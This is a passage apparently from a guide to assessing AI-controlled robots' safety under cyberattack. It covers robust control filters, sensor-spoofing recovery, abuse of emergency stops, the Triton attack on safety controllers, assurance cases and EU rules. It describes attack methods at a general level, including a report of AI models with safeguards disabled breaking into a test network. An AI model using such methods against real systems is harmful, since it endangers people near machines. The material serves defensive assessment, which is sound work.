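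*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a Segway that had to stay within two metres of its starting point. In simulation, the researchers made the measured distance from that point 40 centimetres too short. The estimated position stayed inside the limit, but the simulated Segway crossed it after three seconds. On a real Segway, ordinary errors in the camera-based position had the same effect after 6.7 seconds, without an attacker.

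Their solution adds an allowance for the largest possible measurement error, ε. In the example of the mobile robot, the rule becomes

*v* ≤ α(*d*ₑ − ε − 0.5),

where *d*ₑ is the measured distance. With ε at 40 centimetres, the robot stops when the measurement reaches 90 centimetres. If the measurement is 40 centimetres too long, the true distance is exactly half a metre. If the measurement is correct, the robot has stopped 40 centimetres earlier than necessary. The version that Cosner and colleagues built kept the real Segway inside its limit.

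*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) describes tests of a more recent filter on a Unitree Go2 robot dog. The robot underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18%, and the researchers shifted its estimated position sideways by another 15 centimetres. A standard filter avoided collisions in seven of ten trials, and the new filter, which allows for estimation error, did so in all ten. Ten trials are too few to establish a low collision rate, because ten successes are still compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. In 1,000 simulated drone flights at each error level, tripling the error raised the standard filter's unsafe runs from 0.1% to 17.7%, while the new filter had none at either level. The new filter uses a neural network to calculate its allowance for error, so its safety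 is not mathematically guaranteed.

An attacker who can exceed ε defeats all these filters, so the assessor has to check where the value came from. An independent position fix limits the error an attacker can add, so the cap *e* + *vT* from the previous section can serve as ε. Tests of ordinary sensor error do not provide such a limit.

In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) calculate a camera's error bound from the image itself. They assume that an attacker can change each pixel by no more than a set amount, work out every position that the altered image could represent, and choose a command that suits all of them. In simulation, small image changes steered a taxiing aircraft off the runway unless the filter was running. The images measured only 8 by 16 pixels, and the guarantee covers only changes within the set amount, so it would not cover an attack that replaces a doll with an apple.

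*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) assumes that up to *s* of a drone's sensors are false, without assuming which ones or limiting the size of their errors. The filter leaves out each possible group of *s* sensors in turn, calculates where the drone could be according to the rest, and looks for a command that is safe in every case. Unlike a vote, this method still considers a true reading when other sensors contradict it. But the remaining sensors must be enough to determine the drone's position and speed, and if all the readings pass through one driver, an attacker can falsify more than *s* at once. Sometimes no command is safe in every case, and the drone then receives a command to stop moving. The paper describes this as safe but conservative for its test, in which the drone had to stay within a boundary.

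### Whether there is time to respond

A response works only if the robot can detect the problem, decide what to do and stop before it reaches the hazard:

*T*_detect + *T*_decide + *T*_stop < *T*_hazard.

For a robot moving at a constant speed *v* until it brakes evenly, the distance it needs is

*v*(*T*_detect + *T*_decide) + ½*vT*_stop.

These illustrative figures are for a robot travelling at 1.0 metre per second:

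| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the deviation | 0.5 s | 0.50 m |
| Deciding what to do | 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Braking evenly to a stop | 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| **Total** | **0.9 s** | **0.75 m** |

Suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre from people, and a false position sends it straight towards someone standing still one metre away. The robot needs 75 centimetres to stop, so it breaks the limit and stops 25 centimetres from the person. If the person were walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, they would cover 1.44 metres in the 0.9 seconds it takes to stop, so the two would collide.

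Faster detection helps most, because halving the detection time cuts 25 centimetres from the total, while halving the braking time cuts only 7.5. Driving at 0.7 metres per second with the same brakes would reduce the total to 49 centimetres, just within the margin for someone standing still. The decision need not take long. The worst case Jäger and colleagues measured would add about four millimetres at 1.0 metre per second.

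Slow attacks can take much longer to detect. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) found that small false changes to satellite positions could escape a cumulative test for 15 to 18 seconds. A hidden drift of 20 millimetres per second would move a robot at least 30 centimetres in that time, before it began to respond.

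A filter with an independent measurement of distance avoids this wait, because it can respond to the shrinking gap without first detecting the attack. If that measurement is 0.05 seconds old, the robot in the example needs 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.30 metres.

### Choosing a safe response

The best response depends on what the robot is doing and on whether it can stay still without power.

| | Stop | Slow down | Isolate one sensor | Use a fallback controller | Hand over to a person |
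|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory arm** | Usually best, but can leave a hand trapped | Gives people more time to move away | Needs another trustworthy measurement of the joint | Can retreat along a path known to be clear | Useful for freeing someone or restarting, too slow to prevent impact |
| **Drone** | Cutting the motors makes it fall | Gains time but uses battery | Often possible, because its sensors overlap | Can hover or land if its remaining data is sound | Needs a sound radio link and true information |
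| **Walking robot** | Cutting power can make it fall on someone | May upset its balance if too sudden | Possible for position, riskier for balance | Can crouch before the power goes off | A person can choose the route but cannot balance the robot |
| **Surgical robot** | Holds the instrument still, possibly inside the patient | Gives the surgeon time to notice | Needs a replacement accurate enough for surgery | Can hold its position with brakes | Usually needed to finish the operation |

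Power-off brakes make stopping safer for some machines. Bonaci and colleagues note that the first three joints of the RAVEN II have brakes that prevent the tool from moving if the power fails. A drone in flight has no equivalent. Landing automatically can also be dangerous, because the drone may come down somewhere hazardous or, as Dash and colleagues point out, where the attacker can take it.

Slowing down is a good response to an uncertain warning because, if the alarm is false, it disrupts the robot's work less than a full stop would. The restricted mode that Martín and colleagues proposed could do this, but a part of the robot that the intruder does not control has to enforce the slower speed.

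A robot can also isolate a motor. *RobResilience* (2026) gives the example of a robot under attack that neutralised its compromised left wheels and still finished its task, 1.8 seconds late. This works only if the other wheels can steer and stop the robot.

Handing control to a person takes time, even when they are already at the controls. When Bonaci and colleagues altered the commands of five volunteers operating the surgical robot, the volunteers took 1 to 1.5 seconds to adjust, although they knew an attack might come. A robot moving at 1.0 metre per second would travel 1 to 1.5 metres in that time. An automatic response should therefore remove the immediate danger before the handover. The person also needs information from outside the compromised system, or they will act on the same false data.

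*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots, distinguishes three steps: removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task, and resuming the task. An assessor should score each step separately, because a robot can protect people by stopping safely yet never finish its task, or finish the task after hitting someone.

### Recovering while the attack continues

Researchers have tried to keep a drone's mission going when it is far from a safe landing place. When a false sensor reading creates an error, an ordinary controller keeps correcting it and so pushes the vehicle off course. PID-Piper (2021), an influential early method, adds a machine-learning controller, trained on 30 normal missions, which compares past and present readings and is less sensitive to false ones. *Detection is not enough*, by Dash, Chen and colleagues, reports that vehicles under attack completed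 83% of missions with PID-Piper and 13% with an earlier method. None crashed or stalled with PID-Piper, compared with 37% with the earlier method.

Those results apply mainly to attacks on one kind of sensor. In later simulations by Dash and colleagues, PID-Piper completed every mission when one kind of sensor was attacked, 20% of missions when two were, and none when three or more were. Their newer method, DeLorean, works out which sensors are giving false readings and replaces only those readings, using records from before the attack. It completed every mission with up to three kinds of sensor under attack, and 82% with all five. But a mission counted as complete if the vehicle ended within ten metres of its destination, and the tests had no obstacles.

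*SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) used a stricter standard for recovery, which included staying within height limits and boundaries and avoiding collisions. By that standard, five earlier methods, including PID-Piper and DeLorean, recovered from only 37.5–46% of sudden attacks. The SpecGuard controller, which learned these rules by trial and error in simulation, recovered from 92.1% and had no collisions. It still broke at least one rule in 13.5% of missions, and in 24% when the attack affected two kinds of sensor.

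The researchers also flew a real drone and drove a real rover for 20 missions each, again without a collision. Forty missions are too few to rule out a true collision rate of up to about 7%. SpecGuard also has to run in a part of the system that the attacker cannot alter, so it offers little protection against someone who controls the robot's main computer.

Recovery can cause trouble even when there is no attack. In a modest simulated wind, three methods of identifying false sensors triggered needless recovery in 15% to 20% of flights, and those recoveries delayed missions by more than 10% on average. DeLorean triggered it in 5% of flights, with a delay of about 1%.

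### When an attacker triggers the emergency stop

An attacker can also use a safety response to cause harm. Bonaci and colleagues could trigger the RAVEN II's emergency stop with a single false message that ordered too large a movement, because the robot accepted messages from any sender. By repeating the message, they kept the robot from restarting, which would have made surgery impossible. The software stopped the robot as its designers intended, but stopping during an operation could have left a patient with the surgery unfinished.

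False stops therefore need a limit, as false alarms do. If a stop takes five minutes to clear, one false stop an hour takes up about 8% of a factory robot's working time. In surgery, the acceptable number depends on how quickly the team can switch to operating by hand. The assessor should measure false stops during normal work and, separately, test whether an unauthorised sender can cause them.

Rejecting messages from unknown senders before they reach the safety check is a better solution than making the robot less likely to stop. Bonaci and colleagues found that encrypting messages used about three megabytes of extra memory and no noticeable extra processing time, and they recommend authenticating every message. The hard-wired emergency button should keep working whatever happens on the network. Anyone standing next to the robot can press it needlessly, but that is a smaller risk than a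 button that fails when someone needs it.

### Whether a certified safety scanner is enough

Many factories already have a safety scanner, which uses a laser to detect anyone entering a set zone, and a separate safety controller, which cuts power to the motors. Engineers certify both to stop the robot even after certain internal faults. Neither depends on the AI model, so someone might reasonably object that a hacked model cannot hurt anyone in such a factory.

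The objection is right for many distance and speed hazards. In the earlier example of delayed camera images, a correctly placed scanner would detect the worker directly and stop the arm in time. A safety controller with its own speed sensors can also stop an arm that moves too fast. An assessor should give this equipment more weight than any promise about the AI model's behaviour.

A scanner covers only the zone engineers have given it. Many scanners check a single flat plane near the floor, so they can miss a hand that reaches over it. If the work requires contact with people, they must be allowed into the zone, and the scanner has to be combined with limits on speed and force. A mobile robot may switch between zones as it speeds up or turns. If the main computer chooses the zone, an attacker who controls that computer may be able to select one that is too small.

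The scanner also does not check what the robot is doing to an object. If the arm moved slowly and stayed at a permitted distance, the scanner would not stop it from handing over a hot bolt, pouring bleach into a glass or cutting the wrong item. Preventing these hazards requires the task-level rules, or the physical limits that can replace them. The lidar attacks described earlier do not show that a certified safety scanner would fail in the same way, but its certificate does not rule this out.

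The safety controller can also be a target. In 2017, attackers used malicious software called Triton against Schneider Electric safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. FireEye, the security company that investigated, reported in December that the attackers had reached a computer used to program the controllers and tried to reprogram them. Some controllers detected a mismatch in their code and shut the plant down, which led to the attack's discovery. Staff had left the controllers' physical key switches in the position that allows reprogramming.

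Triton is strong evidence that an attacker can reach a separate, certified safety controller if the controller shares a network with other computers. Triton attacked a chemical plant, not a robot, and did not cause an explosion. The attack also took considerable skill and preparation, so it is weak evidence of how often such attacks are likely to happen. Such an attack could alter much less on the ABB arm, because its safety board is mostly hard-wired.

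An assessor can check who is able to change the safety program, whether the computer used to program it connects to the factory network, and whether a physical key can block changes. The assessor should also check whether the key is turned to the position that blocks them.

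## Judging the safety evidence and keeping it current

After setting the limits, tracing the data and testing the model, the monitors and the stop, an assessor has many measurements. An assurance case organises them into an argument that the robot is safe enough for a stated use. Its top claim specifies what the robot will or will not do. That claim depends on smaller claims that must all be true, each supported by its own evidence.

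The wording of the top claim determines which evidence counts. An uptime log can support "the control system is reliable and available" even if the robot could hit someone. To support "the robot stops before it touches anyone, even if an attacker controls its main computer", somebody has to take over the computer and measure where the robot stops.

### A worked case for a mobile arm

For example, a robot arm on a wheeled base might carry boxes around a warehouse where only adults work. The top claim is that, while the base is driving, the robot stops at least 10 centimetres from anyone who walks towards it at up to 1.6 metres per second, even if an attacker has full control of the robot's main computer. The numbers here are illustrative.

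The case also has to describe the attacker. Karachristou and Clark suggest covering the attacker's type (such as a competitor or a current employee), position, resources, goals and capabilities. Position ranges from physical access to radio range to a network connection. The capabilities are sending, reading and corrupting data, and running commands. The attacker in this example is an outsider on the warehouse network who can do all four on the main computer and knows how the safety equipment works, but cannot touch the robot or bring equipment into the building. The case therefore doesn't cover a dishonest employee who tampers with the robot by hand or a visitor who aims a laser at its scanner. The site needs other protection against them, and this should be stated in the case.

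Three devices protect people without relying on the main computer. A safety scanner stops the robot when anyone comes within 1.2 metres of the base. A safety controller with its own wheel sensors keeps the speed at or below 0.5 metres per second by cutting the power. An interlock stops the wheels and the arm if the arm leaves its cradle while the base is driving.

If the robot takes 0.15 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, the person covers 0.72 metres in that time and the robot covers 0.15 metres. Adding 0.2 metres for scanner error and undetected limbs brings the required separation distance to 1.07 metres, which is 13 centimetres less than the scanner's zone. This result depends on the speed limit. If an attacker could drive the base at 1.5 metres per second with the same braking force, the required distance would be 2.78 metres, more than twice the size of the zone.

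| What must hold | Evidence required | Pass criterion | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The scanner stops the robot in time** | Testers control the main computer while a dummy on a rail approaches at 1.6 m/s from eight directions; an outside camera measures the gap | At least 10 cm left in all 300 runs, with the heaviest load | A smaller gap, or a body part that the scanner misses |
| **The base stays at or below 0.5 m/s** | Testers command full speed and falsify the main computer's speed readings | The outside camera never measures more than 0.5 m/s | A safety controller that takes its speed from the main computer |
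| **The arm stays in while the base drives** | Testers command the arm to extend at full speed | The arm sticks out by no more than 3 cm before everything stops | An interlock that the main computer can override |
| **Nobody can change the safety settings over the network** | Testers with every password on the main computer try for two weeks | Scanner zone and safety program unchanged | One successful change, or a key left in the programming position |

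The 300 runs support an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, but only for approaches like those tested. Recording the gap in centimetres gives more information than recording only a pass or a fail. For example, a robot that stops 23 centimetres away on average, with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, has a comfortable margin. One that averages 13 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, could pass the same test with very little margin.

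The claim covers only driving. The arm needs a separate claim about contact force while it picks up boxes, and another about handing over the wrong item. An attacker could also keep the robot stationary all day without making the driving claim false. If the warehouse cannot accept that, it also needs a claim about availability.

### Evidence that bears on the claim

A reviewer can ask of any piece of evidence whether it would look different if the claim were false. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that an attacker could make the robot hit someone. A month of 99.9% uptime is about as likely for a vulnerable robot as for a sound one, so the suspicion stays at 10%. Now suppose the robot passes the dummy test, which a sound robot would pass 95% of the time and a vulnerable one 5% of the time. The suspicion falls to

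(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%.

These percentages are guesses, but the comparison shows why one hour of the right test can outweigh a year of uptime.

Patch status is useful evidence of how hard it is for an attacker to get in, but it adds little to a claim about the robot's safety once an attacker is in. A high score on clean inputs shows that the AI model is competent, but a model with a backdoor can score just as well.

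Evidence of data integrity can also seem more relevant than it is. *Comparison of cybersecurity and functional safety risk assessments* (Malm, Berger and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Finnish research centre VTT, gives the standard definition of data integrity, which does not cover whether the source of the data is trustworthy.

More relevant evidence includes the worst deviation that goes undetected at the alarm setting staff actually use, and a fallback test timed by an instrument outside the robot. The reviewer should also ask for the failed runs and what the supplier changed after each one. If the supplier adjusted the robot until it passed a test, the results of new attacks by testers who did not build the robot are better evidence than the final score.

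### What the law and the standards require

Two European laws matter most for a robot sold in the EU. One is the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before that date can stay on sale.

Under section 1.1.9 of the regulation's Annex III, connecting another device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical to safety and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not. Where appropriate to the risks, section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation.

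These rules come close to requiring safe behaviour under attack, because they concern hazards to people and not just working software. However, they don't specify which attack to test, what to measure or what counts as a pass, so a manufacturer has to choose how to demonstrate compliance. Another provision helps assessors by requiring manufacturers to make it possible for users to test the safety functions, where applicable, and to supply any special equipment needed for the tests.

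CECIMO, which represents machine-tool makers, asked the European Commission to delay section 1.1.9 and a related logging duty until 11 December 2027. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argues that the requirements are unclear and that the supporting standards would arrive too late. The consultancy IBF Solutions gives prEN 50742, a draft standard on protection against corruption, as an example. The European Trade Union Confederation strongly opposed a delay. The Commission did not commit to one at a meeting in November 2025, according to CECE's *Key takeaways from the November 2025 MEG meeting*. The requirements are still due to apply in January 2027.

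However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, takes machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the gap this leaves. The criticism is fair for AI-specific duties such as data governance, but the general rules on corruption and malicious attempts will apply from January 2027 whether or not a machine uses AI.

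The second law, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024), covers products with digital elements. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Manufacturers must report a serious incident within 24 hours of learning about it and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Lider's *Nova pravila za strojeve i uređaje*. The act requires regular security testing, but a manufacturer can test a robot's passwords and updates without measuring how it moves.

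ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them compulsory. ISO 10218-1 covers the robot itself, and ISO 10218-2 covers the finished application. IEC TS 63074 helps safety engineers work out how a security weakness could disable a machine's safety functions. It draws on IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. IEC 62443 uses security levels, which Malm and colleagues divide into the level a system needs, the level its components can provide and the level the system achieves.

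| Document | Status | Dates and editions | Testing of motion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machinery Regulation** | Binding EU law | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Requires protection from hazards caused by attacks, but prescribes no test |
| **Cyber Resilience Act** | Binding EU law | Reporting since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 | Requires security tests, not motion tests |
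| **ISO 10218-1 and -2** | Voluntary | 2025 editions | Require a cyber threat assessment and safety tests, but apparently not a combination of the two |
| **IEC TS 63074** | Voluntary | 2023 edition | Covers threats to safety functions, but sets no motion test |
| **IEC 62443 series** | Voluntary | Each part has its own date | Includes simulated break-ins, but not measurement of the resulting motion |

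A buyer who wants the dummy test should therefore write it into the contract, with the attacker's assumed access and the pass criterion.

### Why safety and security assessments clash

Safety and security teams often mean different things by "risk". Gleirscher and colleagues explain that safety engineers traditionally calculate it by multiplying the likelihood of a hazard by its severity. Security engineers consider the threat and its access to the system, then a wider set of losses, including trade secrets and reputation. A stolen camera recording may therefore be a serious risk to the security team but irrelevant to the safety team.

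Functional safety and cybersecurity also measure protection differently. Functional safety engineers express the reliability of a safety function in dangerous failures per hour, as Malm and colleagues explain. A rate of one per million hours amounts to one in about 114 years of continuous running. That figure can remain valid for years if staff maintain the equipment. But if someone publishes a way to disable the safety function over the network, every robot of that model can become vulnerable on the same day, even though its parts are as reliable as before.

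The most practical conflict is over updates. After the UK's National Cyber Security Centre renewed its advice in December 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that organisations should deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". If approving a change to a safety function takes eight weeks, the operator can either run unapproved software or leave a known flaw open during that time.

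The mobile arm's design avoids most of this conflict. Its safety claim already assumes that an attacker controls the main computer, so a security patch there cannot make the situation worse than assumed. Staff can install the patch the same day, provided it cannot affect the scanner, the safety controller or the interlock. Only those small, rarely changed parts need the slow approval. The drawback is that the robot can never drive faster than 0.5 metres per second, however good its AI model becomes.

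According to Gleirscher and colleagues, the technical report IEC TR 63069 advocates a security perimeter within which engineers carry out the safety analysis. Safety engineers can then work without considering every possible attack, but their conclusions become unreliable if an attacker gets through the perimeter.

Gleirscher and colleagues favour separate teams that meet at agreed points to exchange information and settle trade-offs. For the mobile arm, the teams would need to meet when they choose their assumptions about the attacker, before they set the scanner's zone, before any change to the safety program and after an incident. They would have to decide, for example, how to lock the controls after several wrong passwords while still letting a technician free someone the arm has trapped.

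### Whether anyone can quantify the likelihood of an attack

Supporters of numerical estimates can point out that organisations have to decide what to protect first, and that refusing to give a number only hides the guess behind that decision. The European Union's Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to estimate risk, taking into account both the severity of a possible injury and its probability. An estimate can still be useful if it is a wide range.

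Sceptics reply that attackers choose their targets and respond to defences, so past attack rates are a poor guide to future ones. Public records of attacks on robots are also too sparse to give a reliable rate. Multiplying several weak guesses can produce a number that looks precise but has no sound basis.

Splitting the probability into parts resolves some of this dispute:

P(injury) = P(attempt) × P(break-in | attempt) × P(injury | break-in).

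The first part depends on what people want to do, and the second can change whenever someone discovers a flaw. Testers can measure something close to the third by taking over the robot themselves and recording whether it makes dangerous contact.

Suppose break-ins lead to dangerous contact half the time with one design and at most 1% of the time with another. Estimates of the break-in rate might range from once in ten years to once in 10,000 years per robot. The first design's yearly risk would then be anywhere from 5% to 0.005%, a range too wide to be much use alone. But if both designs are broken into equally often, the second is at least 50 times safer, whatever the break-in rate.

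This comparison doesn't show whether either design is safe enough, or how much a company should spend on improving it. Those decisions still require a judgement about how often attacks will happen. Where a break-in could cause serious injury, it is more cautious to assume one will happen and test what the robot does next. Rough estimates of frequency are better suited to less critical choices, such as which network port to close first.

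### Changes that reopen the case

An assurance case applies to the robot, site and attacker that the assessor considered. For the mobile arm, these changes should trigger a review:

| Change | What it may invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **New model weights** | Claims about which objects the robot handles and how | Tests with manipulated inputs |
| **New calibration** | Claims that rely on the arm's or the base's position | Comparison with an external measurement |
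| **New firmware** | The stopping claim, if the firmware runs on a safety device | The dummy test and the attempts to change settings |
| **New tool or load** | Braking distance, contact force and the arm's outline | The dummy test and force measurements |
| **New site** | Floor grip, sight lines and assumptions about who is present | Braking tests and a review of the hazards |
| **Greater attacker ability** | Assumptions about what an attacker cannot do | The attempts to change settings, with better tools |

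An ordinary change, such as fitting a heavier tool, can invalidate the claim. If the tool lengthens braking from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the required distance rises from 1.07 to 1.44 metres. The scanner's zone is still 1.2 metres, so the robot could hit someone before it stops, even though every device works as before.

New security measures can create weaknesses. Karachristou and Clark give the example of a camera that logs operators in by recognising their faces but also gives attackers another way into the system. They recommend repeating the threat analysis whenever someone adds or removes part of the robot system.

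According to a summary by the standards catalogue iTeh, the Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after any substantial physical or digital modification that affects safety. An operator should repeat a test after a change even if the change does not meet that definition. Daily software attestation that covers the model and settings files as well as the programs would reveal many such changes. If it finds a mismatch, the operator should suspend the relevant claim until someone has reviewed the change.

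Attackers can become more capable even if nothing about the robot changes. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test did not involve robots, but it is a good reason to revisit assumptions about attackers' skill. The NCSC is urging organisations to review cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. For the mobile arm, the assumption that most needs review is that an intruder on the main computer cannot go on to reprogram the safety controller.

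### Records for an investigator

After an accident, an investigator has to work out what the robot did, what data it acted on and whether someone had altered that data. This requires:

- the robot's motion, as measured by an independent instrument;
- sensor data from as close to the sensor as possible, and the inputs that reached the AI model;
- the model's outputs, including any written plan or explanation;
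- commands before the final safety check and as received by the motors;
- the information on the operator's display;
- fingerprints of the software, model, calibration and safety settings, with the time and account for every change;
- alarms and stops from the safety devices, and the position of any programming key;
- the differences between the recorders' clocks.

Social Europe describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to detect a worker, leaving no record of whether the fault lay with the sensors, the training data or the AI system. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this problem by requiring a log of interventions and safety software versions, kept for five years after each upload. For software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour, it also requires data on safety-related decisions to be kept for one year. But both logs are solely for demonstrating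 compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. A warehouse that wants its own investigator or a worker's safety representative to see them should secure that access by contract.

An intruder may try to delete logs or suppress alarms, and Karachristou and Clark list both as threats. The robot should therefore send copies of its logs to a separate computer that its own accounts cannot alter. A recorder that saves data only after an alarm will miss any attack that doesn't trigger one.

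Continuous video from one camera at five megabits a second takes up 54 gigabytes a day, so many sites will keep it only briefly. An independent position record of four eight-byte numbers, stored ten times a second, takes up about 28 megabytes a day, or 10 gigabytes a year. Keeping that record permanently would let an investigator look for earlier small deviations long after the video has been deleted.

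The inputs need to be complete enough to replay through the same model with and without the suspected change. If the model makes the dangerous choice both times, the change probably did not cause it. Staff should also photograph the area before anyone tidies it, in case it contains a misleading note or object.
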